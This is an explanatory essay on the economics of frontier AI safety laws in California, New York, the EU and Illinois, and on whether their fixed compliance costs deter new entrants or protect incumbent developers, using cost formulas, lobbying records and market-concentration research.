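# Do fixed compliance costs entrench frontier AI incumbents, and how would we tell?

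## Fixed costs, entry and the rules frontier developers face

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed laws that require these companies to assess, limit and disclose the risk that a model helps cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a crippling cyberattack. Much of the cost of complying does not depend on a company's size, because a safety plan takes about as long to write for a start-up as for a giant. Critics therefore argue that the laws protect the biggest developers from new competitors. Defenders answer that the cost of the computing power needed to train a frontier model already keeps almost everyone out, and that the added paperwork hardly matters by comparison.

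A rule entrenches incumbents (firms already selling frontier models) if they face fewer new rivals than they would have faced without it. The disagreement over whether this happens is partly factual and partly due to confusion about the effects of different kinds of cost, which is easier to clear up.

### Fixed, variable and sunk costs

A bakery's rent of $3,000 a month is a fixed cost, because the baker owes it whether the shop sells one loaf or ten thousand. Flour, at perhaps 50 cents a loaf, is a variable cost. The money spent on the painted sign is a sunk cost, because nobody will buy the sign if the shop closes. A cost can be fixed without being sunk, as with the oven, which the baker can sell second-hand for much of its original price.

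Suppose a city requires every bakery to write a food-safety plan, and a consultant charges $5,000 for one. For a shop that sells 20,000 loaves a year, the plan adds 25 cents to the cost of each loaf in the first year. For a chain that sells 2 million, it adds a quarter of a cent. The cost is also sunk, because no other business can use the plan. An AI developer's safety framework resembles that plan, but it takes more people to write and costs more.

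Most compliance costs are not purely fixed. Bigger firms usually spend more on compliance than small ones, but not in proportion to their size. Economists measure this with the cost elasticity, the percentage rise in compliance cost when firm size rises by one percent. If C is compliance cost, S is firm size and ε is the elasticity, then C = a × S^ε, where a is a constant. Compliance cost relative to firm size is C/S = a × S^(ε−1), which falls as the firm grows whenever ε is below 1. The table uses invented numbers to apply this formula to two firms, with revenues of $100 million and $10 billion, and holds the small firm's compliance cost at $5 million.

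| Cost elasticity | Large firm's compliance cost | Small firm's share of revenue | Large firm's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (purely fixed) | $5 million | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | $50 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 (proportional) | $500 million | 5% | 5% |

Using one elasticity for all firms can mislead, because it can vary with firm size. Suppose a rule costs every firm $5 million plus 1% of revenue. The elasticity of compliance cost with respect to revenue is then the variable cost divided by the total cost. It is 1/6, or about 0.17, for a firm with $100 million in revenue and 100/105, or about 0.95, for a firm with $10 billion. A researcher who sampled only the largest firms would conclude that the rule is nearly neutral toward size, which is wrong for the smaller firms that matter for entry.

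### When a rule keeps a firm out

A firm thinking of entering the market compares what it expects to earn with what it must spend. Call its expected operating profit V, counted over the life of the business and before the costs of getting in. Call the ordinary costs of entry K. For a frontier model K is mostly compute (the chips and electricity that training uses), plus data and staff. Call the compliance cost F, with future years' duties included at today's value. The firm enters if

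V ≥ K + F.

Without the rule, a firm would enter if V ≥ K, so the rule changes the decision only for firms whose V is at least K but less than K + F. Firms with V below K would stay out either way, and firms with V at or above K + F would enter either way. The number of firms in between, the marginal entrants, depends on the size of F and on how densely firms are clustered in that range.

The number of entrants a compliance cost deters depends on how many expect a positive surplus smaller than that cost, though people tend to look only at how widely surplus is spread. Suppose the surplus, V − K, of 20 would-be entrants is spread evenly between a loss of $1 billion and a gain of $1 billion, or one firm for every $100 million. A compliance cost of $20 million then deters 0.2 firms on average, so probably none, while a cost of $500 million deters five. But if ten of the 20 expect to clear their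 compute bill by less than $20 million, the same $20 million cost keeps all ten out.

A firm deciding whether to enter compares F with V − K, the profit it expects after paying for compute, so the defenders' point that F is tiny beside K doesn't show that the rule won't deter entry. A firm that expects $1.01 billion in profit before paying $1 billion for compute will stay out if a rule costs $20 million, even though that is only 2% of the compute bill. The defenders have a better argument if outcomes in this industry vary by billions of dollars, because few firms will then have a V − K between zero and $20 million, where the rule would change their decision. This is hard to check because a company that never starts leaves no record.

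Sunk costs add an asymmetry between incumbents and entrants. An incumbent has already spent its K and cannot get most of it back, so it stays in business as long as its operating profit covers the yearly cost of compliance. An entrant must expect enough profit to cover K as well. The same F can therefore deter an entrant without driving out an equally good incumbent.

### Three claims that people run together

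"Regulation entrenches incumbents" can mean that a rule costs small firms proportionally more, that it reduces entry, or that it raises incumbents' profits. People often switch between these meanings within a paragraph, though none implies the next.

As a matter of arithmetic, compliance costs are larger relative to size for smaller firms whenever the elasticity of cost with respect to firm size is below 1 and the rule does not exempt small firms. But this uneven burden deters entry only if some firm would enter without the cost and stay out with it.

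Reduced entry does not necessarily make incumbents richer, because they pay for compliance too. Suppose a rule costs an incumbent $50 million and deters one entrant that would have taken $30 million of its profit. The incumbent is then more entrenched, with one fewer rival, but $20 million worse off. A rule could also increase incumbents' profits without deterring any entrant, if it raises costs for small rivals already in the market and they raise their prices in response.

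Claims about burden, entry and profits each need their own evidence. Compliance budgets are evidence of the burden. Measuring the effect on entry requires an estimate of how many firms would have started without the rule, and the effect on profits could be studied through margins or share prices when the rule arrived. Showing that small firms spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance establishes a burden, but not an effect on entry or profits.

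### What the rules require in December 2026

The costs included in F depend on the law. Two of the main regimes for frontier developers are in force, and a third takes effect on January 1.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
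| Training compute | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| Revenue line for heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each repeat | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training. Lawmakers use the total as a rough proxy for how capable a model is.

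Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The legislature's stated aims include "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier."

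Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report has seven required items, which would fit on a page: a website, a contact method, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also write and publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, secures its model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and manages the risk from models it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, treats these summaries as a duty of all frontier developers,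 but both statutes require them only of large ones.

Gluck points out that neither the California nor the New York law names a test that a developer must run. But a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine, so the company in effect writes its own testing obligation. This also lets it set part of its own fixed cost F, since a cautious framework costs more to comply with than a vague one.

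All frontier developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, within 15 days. If lives are in immediate danger, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The law sets no headcount, but it gives large developers duties that take staff time. They must adopt governance practices to support the framework and run an anonymous channel for safety employees, with a monthly update to whoever raised a concern and a quarterly briefing for officers and directors. Smaller frontier developers are exempt from these governance and channel requirements, but they must respect whistleblower rights and notify employees of them. The civil penalties apply only to large developers.

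The legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. For them, the law mostly adds the cost of formalizing what they already did, whereas a newcomer that grows past the revenue threshold has to write a framework from scratch. The newcomer can read the other developers' frameworks for free, which must make drafting cheaper but doesn't reduce the cost of carrying the framework out.

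**New York.** The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act has changed a good deal since the legislature passed it. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Older summaries still describe the earlier bill. For example, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the New York act has a test based on $100 million of compute spending and fines of up to $30 million, neither of which is in the current law. The definitions in the state code date from 3 April 2026, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* (2026) showed no later change in mid-November.

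The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's thresholds and its ten-topic framework almost word for word. A company that has complied in California can reuse most of the work, but the reporting and administrative rules differ. Frontier developers of any revenue must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened, instead of California's 15 days. Large developers must register with the Department of Financial Services, disclose their significant owners, name three contacts and renew the filing every two years. They must also pay "pro rata shares" of the oversight office's running costs. The act gives no formula for these shares, which would be a pure fixed cost if split equally but proportional if split by revenue. The act has no whistleblower chapter, and it exempts universities doing academic research.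 Registration opened on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January to complete it.

The EU's rules apply from a lower compute threshold and go further into how a company works. CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes two levels. Developers of general-purpose models, roughly those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, must document the model and respect copyright law. Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU treats a model as posing systemic risk. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and tampering.

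The article is vague about how to comply, so the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. A company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the act. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, expect firms that choose another route to face closer scrutiny, which makes the code the practical path for most. The code helps small entrants by giving them ready-made instructions, but the length of those instructions is also a burden.

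Under the code, a company writes a safety and security framework that sets acceptable levels of risk in advance, then a report on each model justifying the decision to release it. Each assessment must cover at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company must run state-of-the-art evaluations for these dangers. CSET mentions benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Sometimes outside experts must also evaluate the model. The company must say who is responsible for overseeing risk and give its safety teams adequate resources. After release, it must keep monitoring and report incidents.

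Much of this compliance cost recurs with every major model, so it is fixed with respect to sales but not releases. A company that ships one model must recover the full cost of the assessment from that model's customers.

Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and levy fines, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Fines are capped at 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the cap is proportionally larger for firms with turnover below €500 million. For a firm with turnover of €50 million, it equals 30% of a year's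 sales.

The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amending law, postponed the rules for many high-risk AI systems but kept those for general-purpose models (DLA Piper, 2026). When the Commission proposed it, the trade group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that it failed to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). This is weak evidence against the view that large companies want the rule because it burdens smaller rivals, since a higher threshold would exempt smaller developers first. But it would also exempt the large companies' own mid-sized models, so one statement proves little. Soder and Prović note that the drafters meant to cover 5 to 15 providers, while about 33 models already exceeded the threshold in mid-2025. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one provider can own several models.

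The fixed cost F depends on an entrant's revenue, how much compute it uses to train its model, and where it offers the model. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and a model trained on 3 × 10^25 FLOP has no obligations under the California and New York laws, but if it offers the model in the EU, it must meet the full set of systemic-risk obligations. If it trains its next model on 2 × 10^26 FLOP, both states will require the one-page report and notice of incidents, and California will also require whistleblower protections. The heavier state duties will apply only once its revenue passes $500 million.

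More firms will meet these thresholds as compute gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reported a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2026 and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them. A federal law could also displace the state rules, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

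State rules are getting heavier for now. Illinois enacted a frontier law in 2026 with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit duty is new, since California dropped audits when it rewrote SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that a large developer must hire an independent auditor with frontier-model expertise every year, and that a company that crosses the revenue threshold after the duty begins has 90 days to hire one.

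## The case that safety rules protect incumbents

The argument starts from the arithmetic of fixed costs. The R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They’re Meant to Prevent*, from a free-market think tank in Washington, compares two firms that each spend $2 million on compliance. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in sales and 20% for a start-up with $10 million. Shares of revenue can also understate the strain, since compliance comes out of profit. The institute's example is the 2011 food-safety law, which costs very small American farms about 6% of their gross sales. The average farm keeps roughly 10% of its sales as income, so compliance would take about 60% of a small farm's profit. (This sets a cost for the smallest farms against a margin for all farms, so the figure is rough.)

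The institute then warns that because of this burden, "potential new entrants to the market may never emerge." Its evidence for this effect comes from other fields, mainly Europe's data-protection law and the falling number of American community banks. Its example of a $10 million start-up also poorly represents firms under the American frontier laws, because those laws' heavier duties begin at a much higher revenue.

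In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. A year later, a federal safety bill that Anthropic had drafted began circulating in Congress, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the point on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, noting that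 leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that richer labs could absorb the costs more easily.

Sacks's objection depends on the word "eventually," because more companies will cross a fixed threshold as compute gets cheaper. A higher or rising threshold would therefore answer much of his complaint. He also objects more broadly to any agency that approves models, which he calls "a DMV for AI," after the American offices that license drivers.

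The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) speaks for start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech." Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy "the #1 threat to Little Tech." Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argued that compliance work pulls a small AI company's people and money away from its product, leaving the market more concentrated. They accept that lawmakers usually mean to target the big platforms. Another a16z essay, *The Precautionary Empire*, adds that "most regulation doesn't hit the big guys the way policymakers suggest," because they already employ lawyers, lobbyists and compliance teams. The firm profits when start-ups face lower costs, but it also sees the accounts of many companies that might enter the market.

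Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023, is the closest example of a real entrant making this case. Cédric O, a co-founder and former French minister, lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company. In interviews for Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), a study of industry influence, two experts independently cited the episode as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. A supporter of the start-up case would describe it as a small firm defending itself against rules that its larger American rivals could afford. Both descriptions fit, and the lobbying does show that a would-be rival to the incumbents expected the rules to hurt it and was willing to use political influence to avoid them.

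### How a firm can gain from a rule it also pays for

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the argument its classic form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something industries acquire from politicians in return for votes and campaign money, whereas economists had usually explained it as a remedy for market failures. An industry might want a subsidy or fixed prices, and would often want control over who may enter. It tends to get its way because a law that adds a few cents to a price costs each customer too little to fight over, while each producer gains a great deal. The R Street Institute points out that in AI, an entry barrier most hurts founders who have not yet started a company, so nobody lobbies for them.

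Stigler's theory does not explain well why some people with no commercial interest in safety rules support them. The institute accounts for this support with Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists," named after two groups that favored laws against Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists favored the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers favored them because they shut the legal competition for a day. In the institute's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists and the large developers are the bootleggers. The institute accepts that many advocates are sincere and that companies may share their worries, but the law can still put most of its cost on small firms.

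Neither theory explains why a company would welcome a cost that it must pay too. Steven Salop and David Scheffman answered that in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Let p be the price a dominant firm charges, c its average cost and q the quantity it sells, so that its profit is q × (p − c). If a rule changes p and c while q stays the same, profit changes by

q × (Δp − Δc).

The firm gains if its price rises by more than its own average cost does. It may also gain when this condition isn't met, because it can adjust how much it sells.

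Suppose an incumbent sells a billion units a year and a rule costs it $50 million, or 5 cents a unit. If the rule hurts rivals enough to push the market price up by 10 cents, the incumbent's profit rises by $50 million. If the price rises by only 3 cents, its profit falls by $20 million.

A compliance cost that grows with sales, such as monitoring every user's requests, makes each extra customer more expensive to serve, so rivals raise their prices soon after the rule takes effect. Writing a safety framework, by contrast, does not change the cost of serving the next customer, so it gives rivals already in the market no reason to charge more. The incumbent gains only if the framework drives out some rivals or keeps out new ones, and if their absence is enough to raise the price. The profit claim therefore depends on the entry claim for most of what current frontier laws require.

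The R Street Institute reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. It argues that this competition gives firms a motive to seek protection from the state. But the same competition makes it harder for incumbents to raise prices by keeping rivals out, because deterring one more entrant will barely move the price while that many developers are already undercutting each other.

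An incumbent is most likely to gain from a safety rule that barely raises its own costs. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that the law would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow." For such a company, the cost increase Δc is close to zero, so even a small price increase is profitable. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law to avoid new spending and force competitors up to their level. But SB 53 requires only developers above the revenue threshold to publish a framework, so it mostly raises costs for large companies that had done less on safety.

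### Costs that come before customers

The cost-share argument compares firms that already have revenue, but an entrant has none. A Fortune opinion piece describes a "compliance trap," in which a start-up must pay for compliance faster than it can earn. It cites Harvard Kennedy School researchers who found that a 200% increase in fixed compliance costs would turn a start-up's operating margin from 13% to minus 7%. That 20-point drop implies that the start-up was already spending 10% of its revenue on compliance, and the result depends heavily on that starting point.

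The article also describes PerceptIn, an autonomous-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance, paid more than $344,000 for each deployment project and later closed. The case did not involve frontier safety law. PerceptIn also paid the compliance cost separately for each project, so a larger rival with more projects would have paid more in total. The case is a better example of a founder underestimating a cost than of a fixed cost that favors larger firms.

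Paying for compliance early hurts a start-up more than an incumbent because the start-up's investors expect higher returns. Suppose a rule costs $20 million two years before a model earns anything. An incumbent that could have earned 10% a year on that money needs $24.2 million in later profit to break even. A start-up whose investors expect 30% a year needs $33.8 million. This argument is much stronger in Europe, where a company with no sales may have to assess its model before release, than in the American states, where the heavier duties apply only once a company has enough revenue.

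Uncertainty about the rules can stop an entrant even when the likely cost is affordable. Suppose a company expects a surplus of $130 million after paying for compute, and compliance will cost either $20 million or $200 million, with equal odds. The average cost is $110 million, so entering now is worth $20 million. If the company waits a year for regulators to settle the question, it can enter only if the cost is $20 million, for a gain of $110 million. Waiting is worth $55 million on average, so it is the better choice unless a year's delay would cost the company more than $35 million. An incumbent has already spent the money and doesn't face this choice. In frontier AI a year's delay could easily cost more than $35 million, which weakens the case for waiting, but an investor with other places to put the money may put it there instead.

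Compliance also takes up founders' time. a16z's *Inside Little Tech* describes teams with short runways (the months before their cash runs out) and no lawyers or policy staff, whose founders can't spare a day to fly to Washington. If one member of a five-person team spends three months on compliance, the company loses 5% of its working year, while a company of 5,000 loses 0.005%. Teams that small do not train models on 10^25 FLOP, so the argument has to be adapted for frontier developers. A lab with 200 employees may have only a handful of people who can design a good test for biological-weapons risk. Those people are probably also among its best researchers, and hiring a law firm would not free them for research.

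### Who pays for which side

AI incumbents have funded opposite sides of the fight over regulation in 2026. If safety rules protected them as a group, and they knew it, we would expect them to lobby together. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a political fund that supports regulation (Earle 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Leading the Future, a fund with links to OpenAI, has spent against it. In a Democratic primary in New York, groups tied to Anthropic ran a $10 million effort for Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. He lost to Micah Lasher, who benefited from Leading the Future's attacks on Bores. Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into funds promoting AI by late 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal figure repeated in Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic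 AI*.

Some lawmakers still see Anthropic's campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." The split between the companies is compatible with that suspicion, since Salop and Scheffman's condition predicts that the firm that can comply most cheaply will favor a rule and its rivals will oppose it. But in that case Anthropic would be hindering other giants, which is a different complaint from shutting out start-ups.

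Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the charge. He said in August that the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and favor smaller ones, Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a level of revenue or training cost, or apply only to the most advanced models. Anyone can check these provisions in the proposals, so they carry more weight than Sacks's or Amodei's account of Anthropic's motives.

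Others criticized the October draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that the company would revise the section overriding state laws. Sacks could be right that the bill covers too many companies, and Hashim that it requires too little of them. A law with wide coverage and light duties would put a small cost on many entrants.

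Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also feared that industry pressure would produce weak regulation or none. The study held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewees' examples included attempts to widen the EU act's open-source exemption and raise its compute threshold. The channels they named most often were agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider (15 interviews), and direct advocacy (13). Most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

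Only three interviews touched on companies using policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said that barriers to entry were beside the point "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs." The other said that developers had no reason to build regulatory moats because their products were not yet a commercial success. That second reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites. The study records expert opinion from before the main laws took effect, and a repeat today might find more suspicion of moat-building.

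Even knowing exactly what companies lobby for would not tell us how a rule affects entry. A firm backs a rule when it expects to do better under it than under whatever it thinks would happen otherwise, which may be a harsher rule. The R Street Institute itself lists this among the reasons AI companies seek influence. The firm's expectation can also be badly wrong. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

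An incumbent's opposition to a rule is no better a guide to whether the rule entrenches it. An incumbent would lobby against a rule that entrenches it if compliance cost it more than it gained from having one fewer rival.

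## Two opposing views: compute costs dominate, or rule design decides

Supporters of frontier safety laws rarely deny that a safety plan costs a small company proportionally more. They answer that the price of compute determines who can build a frontier model, and that the laws don't cover small companies. When SB 53 was still a bill, its revenue threshold was $100 million, not the final $500 million, and supporters pointed out that only OpenAI and xAI had publicly crossed both that threshold and the compute threshold. Training a model at the compute threshold would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024, far more than an early-stage start-up could afford.

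The supporters also argued that conflicting state laws were less of a worry because several states were considering requiring companies to publish a safety policy. A company that wrote one for the first state would spend little more on the next. This has since proved true for the longest document, because New York's framework is nearly a copy of California's.

The extra cost is even smaller for developers that already published frameworks by choice. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025, when most such work was still voluntary.

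### Training cost as the barrier

Economists who study competition in AI mostly see the cost of training as the barrier to entry. *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, calls high fixed training costs the main barrier to entering the market, since a developer pays for training before anyone uses the model. Its example is Meta's plan for a system with 350,000 Nvidia processors at about $30,000 each, or more than $10 billion for the chips alone. If the trend continued for a few more years, a system would cost a trillion dollars, which no government could subsidize.

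According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the market is concentrated "because of high barriers to entry," with the cost of a leading model reaching hundreds of millions of dollars. Bigger companies spread that cost over more customers. Critics make the same argument about compliance costs, which are much smaller.

Bruegel also describes how start-ups get around the barrier. They trade access to their models for computing power from a company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which often sells a competing model. A deal like that cuts the cash a start-up needs for compute but leaves its compliance bill alone, so the sticker price of a training run overstates how far compute outweighs compliance for the firms that do enter. (They still pay, by giving a competitor a share of what they build.)

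### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The compute argument is strongest if frontier AI is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. In symbols, C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a quantity Q. If the market has room for only one or two firms, a safety rule can hardly be what keeps others out.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly. Bruegel notes that by 2024 they expected a market with a few large firms. In a 2024 RAND report, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk adapted the general tests for natural monopoly to the way developers train models.

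Goldstein and Salib (2026) object in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that all of this work predates both cheap open models that closely follow the leaders and training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems whose answers a computer can check. Reinforcement learning weakens the idea that a company with more users gains an unbeatable data advantage, because progress now depends more on building good practice problems than on collecting conversations.

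Goldstein and Salib mainly argue that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but training one about as good six months later is cheap. Better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months, and each further gain in performance takes a much larger increase in compute, so a follower can come close to the leader with far less. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model, which outperformed GPT-4, a model that cost OpenAI more than $100 million. They acknowledge that the $5 million excludes research before the final run, but add that others can now copy the method.

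They also argue that even a leader's training bill is small relative to demand. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of answering users at around $5 billion a year, and OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. On these figures, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model would spend $7 billion, so the market is still a natural monopoly by the textbook cost test. But customers pay $8 billion more than it costs to serve them, enough to cover eight training runs if prices stayed the same. Competition would lower prices, and firms would need to train a new model whenever rivals caught up, so there would be room for fewer firms.

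Recent entry supports the dissent more than the monopoly theory. According to the OECD's June 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and firms usually hold such a position for only a few months. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic" and expects concentration in chips and cloud computing to get worse. Compute costs have not kept everyone out, but much of this entry came before the frontier laws took effect, so the figures can't show what the laws do.

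If Goldstein and Salib are right, compliance costs are no longer negligible for followers. A $20 million compliance cost would be about four times what DeepSeek spent on V3's final run. The thresholds would then matter much more, because they would be such a company's main protection. At the 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $5 million buys roughly 7 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic-risk duties. A follower spending that little would avoid the heavy duties until it used more compute for training.

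Their view also implies that a rule is more likely to deter a firm in a competitive market, where losing one firm matters less. In a market with room for eight firms, the eighth only just breaks even, so a $20 million rule would push it out, but customers would hardly notice with seven firms left. In a market with room for two, the rule is less likely to change anyone's decision, but losing the second firm would leave a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib's case undercuts a popular defense of safety laws, which is notable because both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, a group concerned with catastrophic risk.

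### The same word for different costs

Some people reject the general question because different kinds of regulation burden developers in different ways. Publishing a document takes staff time the first year and less in later years. An outside audit requires a yearly fee and a search for a qualified auditor. A license can cost little to apply for but still delay the release of a finished model.

Even economists who blame compute costs for market concentration find that particular rules matter. The EU AI Act requires developers to respect copyright, including authors' right to refuse to have their work used for training. Bruegel expects strict enforcement to raise the price of data. The largest AI firms have signed licensing deals with media companies, but smaller developers may be unable to pay for data and may leave the market. By contrast, the obligation to publish a contact address, one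 of California's transparency rules, would not drive any developer out of the market.

O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, add that the cost of a given duty will change over time. The two legal scholars say they generally disagree about regulating AI, but they agree that AI systems will do much of the compliance work themselves. Many duties in AI law are tasks that a person does at a computer. If AI agents can do these cheaply, reaching any given level of safety costs less, and lawmakers can lower the cost of a rule by choosing when it starts. The Obama administration's Clean Power Plan is a precedent, since its compliance costs came in well below the first estimates, largely because renewable energy got cheaper.

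Paul Ohm, another law professor, predicts that automation will drive compliance costs close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more costs to remain, including those from physical security, tests that need human participants, and any rule that makes a company wait. By their distinctions, automation would reduce the cost of some existing and proposed duties more than others.

| Duty | What the work consists of | How much AI could take over |
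|---|---|---|
| Transparency report (California, New York) | Paperwork | Nearly all |
| Safety framework | Drafting, and deciding how much risk to accept | The drafting |
| Benchmarks and automated red teaming (EU code) | Computing and engineering | Most |
| Human uplift studies (EU code) | Recruiting and observing people | Planning and analysis only |
| Securing model weights | Software, hardware and guards | Much of the software work |
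| Yearly independent audit (Illinois, from 2028) | An outsider's judgment | Gathering the evidence |
| Waiting period or license | Time | None |

AI can most easily take over the paperwork, which is also the part of compliance that critics most often cite as a fixed cost. Suppose a company spends $20 million a year on compliance, of which $8 million is paperwork and the rest is security, expert testing and management time. If AI removes 90% of the paperwork cost, the total falls to $12.8 million, still more than half the original cost. Judgment is hard to hand over to AI because a California developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine, so someone in charge has to decide what the company can safely promise.

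Automation could also help incumbents more than entrants, at least at first. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favor large companies. A start-up that had to buy its compliance software from a competitor, or wait for an older version, would gain less than the competitor.

### Starting a duty when a machine can meet it

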